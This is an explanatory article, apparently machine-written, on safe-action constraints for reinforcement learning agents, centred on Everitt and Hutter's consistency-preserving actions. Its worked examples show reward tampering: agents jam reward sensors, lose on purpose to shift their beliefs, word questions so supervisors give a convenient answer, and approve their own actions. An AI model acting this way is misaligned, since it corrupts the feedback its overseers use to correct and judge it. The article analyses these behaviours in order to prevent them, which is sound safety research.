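# Safe-action constraints for agents that learn their reward function

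## Rewards, utility functions and wireheading

Safe-action constraints limit what an artificial agent may do while it is still learning which goal its designers meant it to have. They belong to the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns from a numerical score. An agent that understands where its score comes from may find it easier to interfere with the scoring than to do the work, and the constraints are meant to prevent this. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a constraint that forbids any action for which two of the agent's own forecasts about reward differ.

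An *agent* is anything that chooses *actions*, such as a program that plays chess. A *state* is the complete condition of the world at a given moment, including the agent's own sensors. A *reward* is a number that an outside evaluator, human or program, sends to the agent to indicate how well it has done. An action's outcome is seldom certain, so the agent calculates the action's *expected value* by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A line of play that wins with probability 0.6, draws with probability 0.3 and loses with probability 0.1 then has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

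Everitt and Hutter use a chess agent of this sort as their running example. A judge looks at the board and outputs 1, 0 or −1, which is the *true reward*. The agent receives the *observed reward*, which is normally equal to the true reward. A moderately capable agent that maximises observed reward will try to win, since it has no other way of getting a 1. A more capable one can alter its sensor to always report 1. Tampering has an expected reward of 1, compared with 0.5 for the best honest play, so the agent tampers, which is the correct choice given the objective its designers gave it.

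*Wireheading* means gaining reward by interfering with the reward signal, or with the evidence behind it, instead of doing the task. The word goes back to a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a bar that sent current through a wire into the reward centre of the brain. The rats neglected eating to keep pressing. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) treats this experiment as the original case.

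### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) formalizes the problem with a *delusion box*, an imagined device that sits between the world and the agent's senses and runs whatever program the agent sends it. One part of each action therefore acts on the world in the usual way, and the other is a function that the box applies to everything the world sends back. At the start this is the identity function, which passes observations through unchanged, but the agent may replace it with any function, including one that overwrites every reward with the maximum. The box represents any real way an agent could tamper with its inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward.

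Whether a reward maximiser uses the box comes down to a short inequality. Put rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to there being a delusion box in its environment, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Setting the box to output 1 for ever is worth at least P × 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, where the last term generously supposes that a world without a box would pay full reward all the time. The first quantity overtakes the second once

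P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest play will turn to the box by the time it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. One that expects 0.9 will do so by the time it is about 91% sure. The agent can easily pass either threshold, because it can explore and test the box until it is as close to certain as it likes.

Swapping the reward for a goal doesn't help if the designers define the goal in terms of what the agent observes. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets utility when its observations fit a certain pattern, and gets more the sooner that happens, so it has the box print the shortest sequence that fits. A chess program with such a goal would feed itself a picture of a won board. Their agent built to predict its next observation has the box output something monotonous. Of their designs, only the agent that aims to learn as much as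 possible about its environment avoids the problem, because it learns nothing from a box whose program it wrote itself, but that design doesn't help anybody who wants the agent to do some other job.

The reward maximiser can also use the delusion box to falsify only its reward, leaving its other observations accurate. Ring and Orseau then allowed the environment to rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the optimal reward maximiser behaved exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its own code intact, because once the box guarantees full reward, the agent can lose that reward only if its code changes.

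Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments" and claim full proofs for few of them. Their agents are variants of AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which weighs every computable environment and cannot run on any real computer. But the central inequality depends very little on that idealisation. It assumes an agent that maximises expected reward and has discovered the delusion box. According to LessWrong's *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and that its users could not train it as they intended.

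### Utility over a model of the world

Here, a *utility function* assigns a number to each state of the world. Suppose the chess agent maximises expected utility, with a utility of 1 for states in which it has won on the board and −1 for states in which it has lost. Tampering with the sensor now gains it nothing, because that changes the reading but not the board. If honest play has an expected utility of 0.5, honest play with a doctored sensor also has 0.5. Everitt and Hutter compare the two designs using Robert Nozick's experience machine, a hypothetical device that offers perfectly pleasant delusions but cuts off all contact with real life. The reward maximiser would plug itself in, but the utility maximiser would not.

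An agent has no direct access to the state of the world, only to observations, which the delusion box falsifies. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) addresses this problem by splitting the utility calculation into two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its whole history of actions and observations, then computes utility from the variables in that model. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, so he judges them reasonably happy. A film on television may fool his eyes for two hours without changing what he believes about the dogs.

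In symbols, if h is the history so far, q the learned model and z one possible course of the model's hidden variables, the utility of the history is

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z),

which is the utility of each possible hidden story, weighted by how probable the agent thinks the story is.

In one of Hibbard's two toy cases, the environment contains a variable that is either true or false. The environment draws a new value at random every four steps. The agent gets a reward of 1 each time the guess it made on the previous step matches the variable. It also has a switch that replaces what it sees with a value it chooses, like a small delusion box. With the switch off, the agent can predict the variable with certainty on three steps out of four and has to guess at random on the other, for an average reward of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. With the switch on, it loses track of the variable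 and averages 0.5, so it leaves the switch off.

In the other case, the agent has to infer a variable it never sees from two that it does. At each step there is a 1% chance that the usual sequence breaks, which makes old observations unreliable, so the agent has to keep observing. In both cases the agent scores well only if its estimate of the hidden variable is accurate, and blinding itself would make the estimate worse. However, Hibbard points out that in a fully predictable environment, an agent that has learned the model has no further reason to observe. He also proved that the agent would not rewrite its utility function into one that favours delusion, provided that the environment cannot affect its program and that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain.

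Hibbard acknowledges that his two examples are not a general proof, and Everitt and Hutter found a case where the argument fails. A state includes the condition of the sensors, so a utility function over states can depend on the sensor reading. An agent with that function will tamper with its sensor just as a reward maximiser would. A utility function that ignores the sensors protects against this, but someone has to write it.

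### Learning the utility function

The function is easy to specify for chess, because the rules define a win exactly, but nobody has such a definition for a goal like making humans happy. The agent also evaluates the function on its own internal representation of the world. If that representation is a neural network whose workings its designers can't read, they may not know how to refer to a human in it, let alone a happy one. Hibbard's agent has the same problem. Its designers might specify "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", but the agent must then find something in its learned model that corresponds to John Smith and to his health, and it may find nothing. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, calls the direct coding of values very challenging and warns that mistakes could have strongly negative consequences. *What is ambitious value learning?* makes the related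 point that even small errors in a specification can produce bad results.

Rewards avoid these problems because the evaluator only has to judge the results and assign a matching number, without a theory of happiness or access to the agent's internals. The central trade-off in this subject is therefore that rewards are easy to give but easy to subvert, while a well-made utility function resists subversion but is very hard to make.

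Daniel Dewey proposed a way between them in *Learning What to Value* (2011). As LessWrong's *Value learning* summarises it, his agent resembles AIXI but considers all possible utility functions, each weighted by its probability, where an ordinary utility maximiser has a single function fixed in advance. Such an agent is a *value learner*. The function that the designers actually want it to maximise is the *true utility function*; the agent doesn't know it at the outset and treats what it observes as evidence about it. In one way of writing the rule, the value of an action a is

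V(a) = Σ_h P(h | a) · Σ_u P(u | h) · u(h),

where h now ranges over the possible future histories and u over the candidate utility functions. The agent asks how likely each future is, what it would believe about the true utility function in that future, and how good the future would be by the lights of those beliefs.

An example from a forum post, *Value learners & wireheading*, shows why to use the agent's later beliefs. A drone has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who is equally likely to be at home or at work, and it can find out which before it flies. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and enquiring subtracts 0.1. If the drone judges every plan by its present beliefs, either destination is worth 0.5 whatever it finds out, so enquiring and then flying is worth 0.4 and the drone doesn't enquire. If it judges each future by what it will believe by then, the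 same plan is worth 0.9, so it has a reason to enquire first.

That design also gives the agent an interest in what it will later believe. The post argues that traditional wireheading cannot arise in Dewey's abstract scheme, because the update from history to beliefs is a fixed rule rather than a physical part the agent could tamper with, and because no action can deliberately raise the probability of one utility function as long as the rule is well behaved. The problem arises when people supply the evidence and the agent can influence them. As a test, the post suggests asking whether pressing an imaginary button that rewrites human brains would have positive expected utility for the agent. Even a program that only flags pictures of the digit 9 can fail this test if it scores its plans by a future utility function that depends on human feedback. The argument therefore depends on the meaning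 of "well behaved", which can be defined fairly exactly using probability theory.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Bayes' rule tells an agent how to revise a belief. If H is a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E).

The *prior* is the probability of H before seeing E, and the *posterior* is its probability afterward. The posterior equals the prior multiplied by the probability of E if H is true, divided by the overall probability of E.

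Suppose a chess value learner is unsure of the rules. It gives probability 0.8 to the normal rules, under which checkmating the opponent wins, and 0.2 to reversed rules, under which the checkmated side wins. It knows that the judge announces the wrong result in one game out of five. If the agent checkmates its opponent, it should observe a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 under the normal rules and 0.2 under the reversed rules, so the overall probability of observing a 1 is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

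| Observed reward | Probability of observing it | Belief in the normal rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94 |
| −1 | 0.32 | 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.50 |

The average of the two later beliefs, each weighted by its probability, is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, which is the belief the agent began with. The expected value of the posterior must always equal the prior, so a likely small rise balances an unlikely large fall. Yudkowsky named this law in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, but the law is older than the name. Statisticians know it as a case of the law of total expectation, and Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* cites Goldstein (1983) for it.

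A belief that is certain to rise whatever happens should have been higher to begin with. Yudkowsky illustrates a breach of this principle with a witch trial, drawn from the account of Friedrich Spee, who heard the confessions of the accused. If the woman fled, this was taken as proof of her guilt, and if she stayed, the devil was said to have detained her. Everitt and Hutter give an everyday example. Deciding to look in the fridge should not change anyone's belief about whether there is milk in it, though seeing the milk should. Wireheading corresponds to holding a photograph of milk in front of one's eyes while looking.

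Suppose the chess player fixes its sensor at 1 before the game ends. If it still interprets the reward as though the judge had sent it, its belief in the normal rules is certain to rise to 0.94, so its average later belief is 0.94 when it should be 0.80. An agent that accounted for its own tampering would know that the sensor would read 1 under either set of rules, so it would learn nothing from the reading and its belief would stay at 0.80. The chess player violates Everitt and Hutter's constraint because it uses one set of probabilities to predict the reward and another to interpret it.

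## An agent that learns its utility function from rewards

Everitt and Hutter reduce the problem to a single action and a single reward. The agent's action a, such as moving a chess piece or rewiring a sensor, leads to a state s. The *principal*, the human or program whose goals the agent should serve, assigns the state its true reward ř = u*(s), where u* is the true utility function. The state's *delusion function* d then converts the true reward into the observed reward, r = d(ř), and the agent receives only r.

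The delusion function d is part of the state because the state includes the agent's sensors. If the sensors work, d is the identity function and r = ř. If the agent has jammed its reward sensor at 1, d is the constant function that turns every true reward into 1. The principal judges the actual state and never makes a mistake, so any difference between the true reward and the reward the agent observes comes from d. The model also assumes that rewards are bounded and that there are finitely or countably many states, rewards and candidate utility functions, so that all the averages below exist.

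### Two sets of beliefs

The agent uses one set of probabilities, B, to predict what will happen. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r in that state. A reinforcement learning agent that plans with a model of its environment needs nothing else. It values an action by its expected observed reward:

V^RL(a) = Σ_{s,r} B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r.

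These predictions cover the sensors as well as the board. If the agent knows that an action will jam its sensor at 1, then B(r = 1 | s) is close to 1 for the resulting state, regardless of the game's outcome.

The other set of probabilities, C, concerns the true utility function. The agent starts with a prior C(u) over a class of candidates, each of which assigns a number to every state. Reaching a state tells the agent nothing about which candidate is true, so C(u | s) = C(u), and only the reward counts as evidence. Because the principal never errs, each candidate predicts exactly one true reward for each state: C(ř | s, u) is 1 if u(s) = ř and 0 otherwise. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior

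C(u | s, ř) = C(u) · C(ř | s, u) / C(ř | s),

where C(ř | s) is the combined prior probability of all the candidates that assign ř to the state.

The agent learns by eliminating candidate utility functions. Suppose three candidates have prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and assign a certain board the values 1, 1 and −1. After receiving a true reward of 1 for that board, the agent discards the third candidate and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375. One contrary reward rules out a candidate permanently because the rewards are always correct. If a judge sometimes announced the wrong result, the reward would only shift the probabilities.

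### Learning from the reward that arrives

The agent cannot apply this rule as it stands, because it never receives the true reward. Everitt and Hutter therefore put the observed reward in its place:

C(u | s, r) = C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s),

where C(r | s, u) is now 1 if u(s) = r and 0 otherwise. They defend the substitution with an assumption about accidents: unless the agent deliberately chooses a self-deluding action, its sensors will work and r will equal ř. People who train reinforcement learning agents already take this for granted when they treat the reward they send as the reward that arrives.

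A more direct solution would be to give the agent the probabilities B(r | s, ř) of observing reward r in state s when the true reward is ř. The agent could then infer the true reward from the observed one and maximise it. Everitt and Hutter think that this would probably solve the wireheading problem outright, but they fear that in most settings nobody could specify the probabilities correctly. The designers would have to recognise a tampered sensor in the agent's own representation of the world, and they may be unable to read that representation.

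The substitution is risky because the agent also uses the posterior to evaluate plans that involve tampering. When the agent considers jamming its sensor, B correctly predicts a reward of 1, and C then treats that reward as the principal's true evaluation. The assumption about accidents doesn't cover this case, because the tampering would be deliberate. The substitution is therefore sound only for an agent that has no incentive to tamper, and Everitt and Hutter rely on their constraint on actions to remove that incentive.

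### Why learning alone changes nothing

*Value reinforcement learning* (VRL) combines the two sets of beliefs in one formula:

V(a) = Σ_{s,r,u} B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s).

This is Dewey's rule for value learners, with the history reduced to one state and one reward. An agent that maximises V over every available action is an *unconstrained* VRL agent.

Such an agent appears to care about the state of the world, since the last factor in the formula is u(s) and the reward enters only as evidence. However, Everitt and Hutter prove that it values every action exactly as a reward maximiser would. Take any state s and observed reward r. The posterior is zero for every candidate with u(s) ≠ r, so each candidate that survives assigns the state the value r. The inner sum is then

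Σ_u C(u | s, r) · u(s) = r · Σ_{u: u(s) = r} C(u | s, r) = r,

because the surviving probabilities add up to 1. Putting r back into the formula for V gives

V(a) = Σ_{s,r} B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r = V^RL(a).

The agent infers that a state's value is exactly the reward it observes there. It therefore treats jamming the sensor at 1 as a way to reach a state worth 1.

Everitt and Hutter's proof implicitly assumes that at least one candidate assigns the value r to the state. Otherwise, C(r | s) is zero and the posterior is zero divided by zero. A large and varied class of candidates will usually meet this condition, but a small one may not, and their own chess example includes a case where it fails.

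A related identity holds over many steps. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) considers an agent that acts for n steps and maximises whichever reward function it has learned by the end. Let ρ be the rule that turns the complete history h_n into probabilities over reward functions R. The agent behaves exactly as if it had been maximising one fixed function all along:

R^ρ(h_n) = Σ_R P(R | h_n, ρ) · R(h_n).

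The learning rule is thus part of the goal. If some histories lead the agent to adopt a reward function that assigns high rewards, R^ρ is high for those histories, and the agent has a reason to bring them about. In one-step VRL, R^ρ is the observed reward.

### A chess agent that loses on purpose

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with a very small version of chess, in which the agent can reach only two boards: a neutral one, s₁, and one on which it has lost, s₂. The possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1. Along with its move the agent may choose any delusion function, and it predicts the result of both choices with certainty. It considers two candidate utility functions:

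| Candidate | Prior probability | Neutral board s₁ | Lost board s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (true) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent's beliefs are sensible, since it gives the true function twice the probability of the other. Its designers would want it to head for the neutral board. Suppose it instead loses and jams its sensor at 1. It is then certain to observe a 1, and only u₂ assigns a value of 1 to a lost board, so

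C(u₂ | s₂, r = 1) = (1/3 · 1) / (2/3 · 0 + 1/3 · 1) = 1.

The agent predicts that it will become certain of u₂, which assigns 1 to a lost board, so the plan has a value of 1. The neutral board with a working sensor has a value of 0 because both candidate utility functions assign it 0. The agent therefore deliberately loses the game and receives −1 under the true utility function, the worst result available.

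| Action | Observed reward | Later belief in u₂ | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral board, working sensor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Lost board, working sensor | −1 (probability 2/3) or 1 (probability 1/3) | 0 or 1 | −1/3 |
| Lost board, sensor jammed at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neutral board, sensor jammed at 1 | 1 | undefined | 0 |

If the agent loses honestly, its later belief in u₂ will be either 0 or 1, but the average is 1/3, the same as the prior, as conservation of expected evidence requires. Jamming the sensor raises this average to 1. An agent that took the jamming into account would keep its belief in u₂ at 1/3 and value the plan at −1/3, the same value it would give an honest loss.

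Lowering the prior probability of u₂ doesn't help. Even if the agent gave u₂ a prior of one in a million, a reward of 1 on the lost board would eliminate u₁ and leave u₂ with a probability of 1, so the plan would still be worth 1. Only a prior of exactly zero would prevent this, but designers who could rule out every wrong candidate in advance would have little need for a learning agent.

The last row of the table is the exception to the proof. No candidate assigns 1 to the neutral board, so the posterior doesn't exist, but Everitt and Hutter give tampering there a value of 0 because both candidates assign that board 0. A plain reward maximiser would value tampering at 1 on either board. The value learner strictly prefers to lose before tampering, because it needs a board to which some candidate assigns 1. Adding a third candidate, however improbable, that assigns 1 to the neutral board would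 raise the value of tampering there to 1 as well.

### Learning from behaviour and advice

The principal can also communicate through actions or advice instead of numbers. Everitt and Hutter let r stand for any evidence about value, so their model covers *inverse reinforcement learning* and one form of *apprenticeship learning*. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers a utility function from what a human does, so r is a human action and C(r | s, u) is the probability that a human with utility function u would take that action in state s. In this form of apprenticeship learning, the agent asks the human what to do and infers a utility function from the advice, so r is a recommended action and C(r | s, u) is the probability that such a human would recommend it in state s.

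The identity V = V^RL no longer applies, because r is no longer a number that the agent can mistake for the value of the state. The agent can still gain by falsifying the evidence, though. Suppose the chess agent learns by watching a teacher, who sees the lost board and either takes back the losing move or lets it stand. The teacher lets it stand with probability 0.1 if u₁ is true and 0.9 if u₂ is true. The agent loses on purpose and doctors its camera to show the teacher letting the move stand. Its belief in u₂ then rises from 1/3 to

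(1/3 · 0.9) / (1/3 · 0.9 + 2/3 · 0.1) ≈ 0.82,

and it values the lost board at about 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. That is less than the 1 it could get from a jammed reward sensor, but still better than the honest 0.

Advice can be unreliable even if all the sensors work. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) imagine a robot that finds paperclips easier to make than pencils, so it words its question to its supervisor so that the answer will almost certainly be "paperclips". They add that a more intelligent learner would not be misled by the answer, because it would realise that the supervisor was going to say "paperclips" regardless of what they wanted. They also imagine an AI that runs a city according to preferences its residents submit through a website. The AI discovers that it can submit preferences too, and soon approves all its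 own actions.

That remark relates to a dispute over whether a properly designed learner would ever behave like this. Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that an agent able to predict and manipulate people could make them confirm whichever reward function was easiest to maximise. His criticism covered *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a human and an agent work together to maximise a reward function that only the human knows. In the comments, Paul Christiano replied that he could not construct any Bayesian agent that did this. An agent that learns from what people say must believe that their words reflect their preferences, and if it doesn't realise that its own actions affect those words, it has no reason to try to influence them.

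Another commenter, jessicata, gave a numerical example of this reply. An agent believes there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. Giving them heroin is worth 5 if they like it and −5 if they don't. The person will later say whether they like it, and the agent expects their answer to be right 80% of the time whether or not it has given them the drug. Giving the heroin has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, and the agent would get equally good information without giving it, so it doesn't. The agent's forecast may be wrong, since someone on heroin may well say yes regardless, but the same mistake affects both how it predicts the answer and how it interprets it.

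The result changes if the agent has two inconsistent models. If it accurately predicts that anybody on heroin will say yes, but still treats the yes as 80% reliable, it expects to end up about 73% sure that the person likes heroin, because 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12) ≈ 0.73. It then values giving the drug at about 2.3. Christiano had allowed for such a case when he said that manipulation could appear if the designers specified directly how the agent should update its beliefs, or if the person's preferences resulted from the agent's actions. VRL falls under the first exception, because its posterior is a fixed rule for interpreting rewards that ignores what B predicts about the sensors.

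Armstrong objected that an agent which assumes people are perfectly rational could predict the effect of the heroin and still conclude that the person really likes it in those circumstances. He also thought that most proposals for value learning failed to keep preferences independent of the agent's actions. Christiano's reply therefore seems right about agents that use one model to predict and interpret, provided the model treats the preferences as already settled, but it doesn't show that designers will manage to build such agents. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) compares cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with other schemes when the reward data are unreliable.

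### Utility functions that reward delusion

In the chess example, the agent tampers to change its beliefs. Everitt and Hutter call this indirect wireheading. In direct wireheading, the agent tampers because its utility function assigns a higher value to states in which its sensors give false readings. This can happen even if the agent has nothing left to learn.

To separate the two problems, Everitt and Hutter divide each state into an *inner state* š, which includes the chessboard and the rest of the world, and the delusion function d. A utility function is *inner-state-based* if changing d never changes its value, so that u(š, d) = u(š) for every d. For such a function, the expected utility of an action is

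V_u(a) = Σ_{š,d} B(š, d | a) · u(š) = Σ_š B(š | a) · u(š).

The delusion function drops out in the last step because the sum over d adds up the probabilities of all the sensor conditions that could accompany a given inner state. Two plans that lead to the same board therefore have the same value, whatever they do to the sensors.

This is a formal version of Hibbard's argument, though Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter that he considered his functions different in spirit. Hibbard's agents have a reason to keep their sensors working, whereas the formula here only makes the agent indifferent to whether they work, so the agent would still jam a sensor if that improved the board.

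The counterexample is a utility function that equals the reward reading itself:

u^RL(s) = d(u′(s)),

where u′ is any function that generates the true reward. If the agent jams its sensor at 1, d returns 1 for every input, and u^RL assigns the state the maximum value.

A value learner also can never use observed rewards to eliminate u^RL if it is among the candidates, because u^RL(s) = d(u*(s)) = r in every state, where u* is the true utility function. While the sensors work, u^RL equals u*, so accurate rewards cannot distinguish them. Once the agent tampers with its sensors, a false reward may eliminate u* but not u^RL.

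The remaining protection is a low prior probability. Suppose an agent gives u^RL probability w and the true function 1 − w, and evaluates its plans by these present beliefs. Honest play is worth 0.5 under either function. Tampering takes effort that reduces the expected result on the board to 0.4, but guarantees a reading of 1. The agent then tampers if

w · 1 + (1 − w) · 0.4 > 0.5,

which holds once w is greater than 1/6. Everitt and Hutter suggest that functions like u^RL may have too little weight to create a sufficient incentive. This depends on tampering having a cost, because with no cost at all, any positive w would tip the balance.

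Excluding such functions would remove direct wireheading, since any weighted average of inner-state-based functions is also inner-state-based. It would not remove indirect wireheading. In the chess example, both candidates depend only on the board, and the agent still deliberately loses. Excluding these functions also requires the designers to know which parts of the agent's representation describe its sensors, which they would not know if the representation is opaque.

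Everitt and Hutter therefore consider a weaker requirement. A utility function is approximately inner-state-based, with error ε, if its value never changes by more than ε when the sensors go from working to deluded. The expected utility of any action is then within ε of what it would be if the sensors worked. An agent with ε = 0.01 would give up at most 0.01 in expected utility on the board for a deluded sensor.

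One suggested way to construct such functions is to write the state as a long string of bits, apply the same small function to every short window of the string, and add the results. If each window is 20 bits long, a sensor that occupies 100 bits of a million-bit state overlaps only 119 of the nearly one million windows, so tampering with it can affect only a tiny share of the total.

The construction assumes that neighbouring parts of the string describe neighbouring parts of the world, that the sensors take up little of the world, and that the principal cares roughly equally about every region. The last assumption might suit a goal like happy people everywhere, but it doesn't suit the chess agent, whose judge cares only about the chessboard. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether such a restriction is necessary, since the class of all computable utility functions may carry no substantial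 risk.

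## Restricting the agent to consistency-preserving actions

A value learner whose candidate utility functions depend only on the chessboard still has a reason to jam its reward sensor, because the false reading changes what it will believe about the true utility function. Everitt and Hutter remove that reason by limiting which actions the agent may choose. For every state an action could lead to, the agent compares two probability distributions. B(r | s) is its forecast of the reward it will observe there. C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility function assigns the state the value r, which the agent finds by adding up the prior probabilities of all the candidates that do so:

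C(r | s) = Σ_u C(u) · C(r | s, u).

In slides for a talk in June 2016, Everitt and Hutter called B the agent's physics, which includes its sensors, and C its ethics.

### The consistency assumption and the constraint

The constraint works only if the two distributions agree when nobody has tampered with anything. Everitt and Hutter therefore assume that, in every state whose delusion function d is the identity,

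B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r.

In the small chess example, the agent gives u₁ a probability of 2/3 and u₂ a probability of 1/3. This *consistency assumption* then requires it to predict that, if it loses with a working sensor, it will observe a reward of −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3.

An agent could easily violate this assumption. Suppose its designers trained the forecasting part on thousands of finished games, so that it predicts with certainty a reward of −1 for a lost board, but left the prior over utility functions at 2/3 and 1/3. B would then assign −1 a probability of 1, while C would assign it 2/3, and a legitimate loss would look like tampering. The two parts must therefore contain the same information about rewards, and designers need a way to ensure this.

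An action a is *consistency-preserving* (CP) if, for every reward r and every state s,

B(s | a) > 0 implies B(r | s) = C(r | s).

The agent discards every action that fails this test and chooses the remaining action with the highest VRL value V(a). The test applies to every state the agent thinks possible, however unlikely, so a chess move with a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the sensor jammed at 1 on a lost board would fail. This standard is severe for a physical machine, and Everitt and Hutter leave open whether the equality could instead hold on average over the possible states.

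Under the consistency assumption, any action that is certain to leave the sensors working passes the test, but so do some self-deluding actions. For example, fixing the sensor at 0 on the neutral board passes because both candidates assign that board 0 anyway.

Everitt and Hutter also assume that at least one CP action exists, since otherwise the agent would have no action to choose. One action that is certain to leave the sensors unchanged is enough, and doing nothing might qualify. But if every available action carries some small risk of a sensor fault, the strict form of the test could exclude them all. Everitt and Hutter warned in 2018 that a related test for whole policies may sometimes exclude every policy, for instance when the agent's planning component can perfectly predict what its learning component will come to believe.

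### Why a jammed sensor fails the test

The four plans from the chess example show how the comparison works. Each cell lists the probabilities of the rewards −1, 0 and 1, in that order.

| Resulting state | Forecast B(r \| s) | Implied by beliefs, C(r \| s) | CP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral board, working sensor | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | Yes |
| Lost board, working sensor | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | Yes |
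| Lost board, sensor jammed at 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | No |
| Neutral board, sensor jammed at 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | No |

Jamming the sensor changes the forecast, because the agent knows what the sensor will read. It doesn't change C(r | s), because both candidates depend only on the board, which stays the same. The agent therefore forecasts a reward of 1 with certainty for a state that it thinks has only a one-in-three chance of being worth 1. An agent that had no idea which boards are good, and so gave each of the three rewards a probability of 1/3, would have the same gap between the two probabilities. The gap disappears only if the agent is already practically certain that the state is worth 1.

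Designers do not have to explicitly forbid the agent from jamming the sensor, because the constraint rules out the action when the agent predicts its result. A less capable agent might not realise that an action jams the sensor. It would then make its ordinary forecast and the constraint would allow the action, but the agent would have no reason to prefer it because it would expect no extra reward.

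### The proof

Everitt and Hutter first show that a CP action cannot shift the agent's beliefs about utility in a direction the agent can foresee. They call an action *expected-ethics-preserving* if, for every candidate u and every state s the action might lead to,

C(u) = Σ_r B(r | s) · C(u | s, r).

The right-hand side averages the agent's later belief in u over the possible rewards, weighting each by how likely the agent thinks it is. This equality is closely related to a principle that Armstrong (2015) named "conservation of expected ethics" in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*.

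To prove that every CP action has the property, write out the posterior using Bayes' rule:

Σ_r B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = Σ_r B(r | s) · C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s).

Since the action is CP, B(r | s) and C(r | s) are the same number, so they cancel:

= Σ_r C(u) · C(r | s, u) = C(u) · Σ_r C(r | s, u).

Under any one candidate u, the probabilities of all the possible rewards add up to 1, so the result is C(u).

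The cancellation is invalid for a reward with C(r | s) = 0, because the posterior is then zero divided by zero. But for a CP action, B(r | s) must also be zero, so the agent never expects to observe such a reward and can leave it out of the sum. The constraint therefore avoids the undefined case that arose when the unconstrained agent jammed its sensor on the neutral board.

The main theorem follows by substitution. The VRL value of an action is

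V(a) = Σ_{s,u} B(s | a) · [Σ_r B(r | s) · C(u | s, r)] · u(s).

For a CP action, the expression in square brackets equals C(u), which leaves

V(a) = Σ_{s,u} B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s).

The observed reward no longer appears in the agent's value calculation. The agent values an action by the states it may lead to, using its current beliefs about which utility function is true, as a utility maximiser with the fixed function Σ_u C(u) · u(s) would.

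For the unconstrained agent, V(a) equals the expected observed reward. For a CP action, V(a) equals both the expected observed reward and the expected utility, because if B and C agree about a state, the average observed reward there is also the average utility that the candidates assign to it. The constraint therefore restricts the agent to actions whose expected reward equals their expected utility, without changing how it values actions. For example, an honest loss has an expected reward of −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, and its expected utility is also −1/3.

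The cancellation requires only that the probabilities C(r | s, u) add up to 1, so r need not be a number. Everitt and Hutter say only that they expect the constraint to be adaptable to agents that learn from human behaviour or advice, but the one-step algebra applies to these agents unchanged. For example, the agent that doctored its camera to show a teacher letting its losing move stand forecasts that observation with probability 1, while its beliefs imply a probability of 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.37, so the plan fails the test.

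### The chess agent under the constraint

Without the constraint, the chess agent lost on purpose and jammed its sensor, a plan it valued at 1. That plan is no longer available. For the actions that remain, the theorem gives

- neutral board: 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0 = 0;
- lost board: 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3.

The agent heads for the neutral board, as its designers wanted, because it assigns u₁ a higher probability than u₂. A different prior could reverse the choice. If the agent gave u₂ a probability of 2/3, an honest loss would be worth 1/3 and it would try to lose. The constraint stops the agent from acting to make a convenient utility function seem more probable, but it can't correct a mistaken prior before any rewards arrive.

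In the slides, Everitt and Hutter illustrate the same limitation with an agent that can bake a cake, kill a person, or kill the person and jam its sensor at 1. The agent gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two utility functions. One assigns 1 to cake and 0 to death, and the other does the reverse. An unconstrained agent takes the third option because it guarantees a reward of 1, and ends up certain that killing was right. A constrained agent can't take that option, because it would then predict a reward of 1 with probability 1, while its beliefs about the utility functions imply a probability of 0.5.

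However, the constrained agent values baking and killing equally, at 0.5, so it picks between them arbitrarily. If it kills the person with a working sensor, it gets a reward of 0 and correctly concludes that people prefer cake, but only after the person is dead.

### Why the agent can still learn

The constraint requires the average of the agent's possible later beliefs to equal its current belief. The agent can still learn, because the belief it actually ends up with can be very different from its current one.

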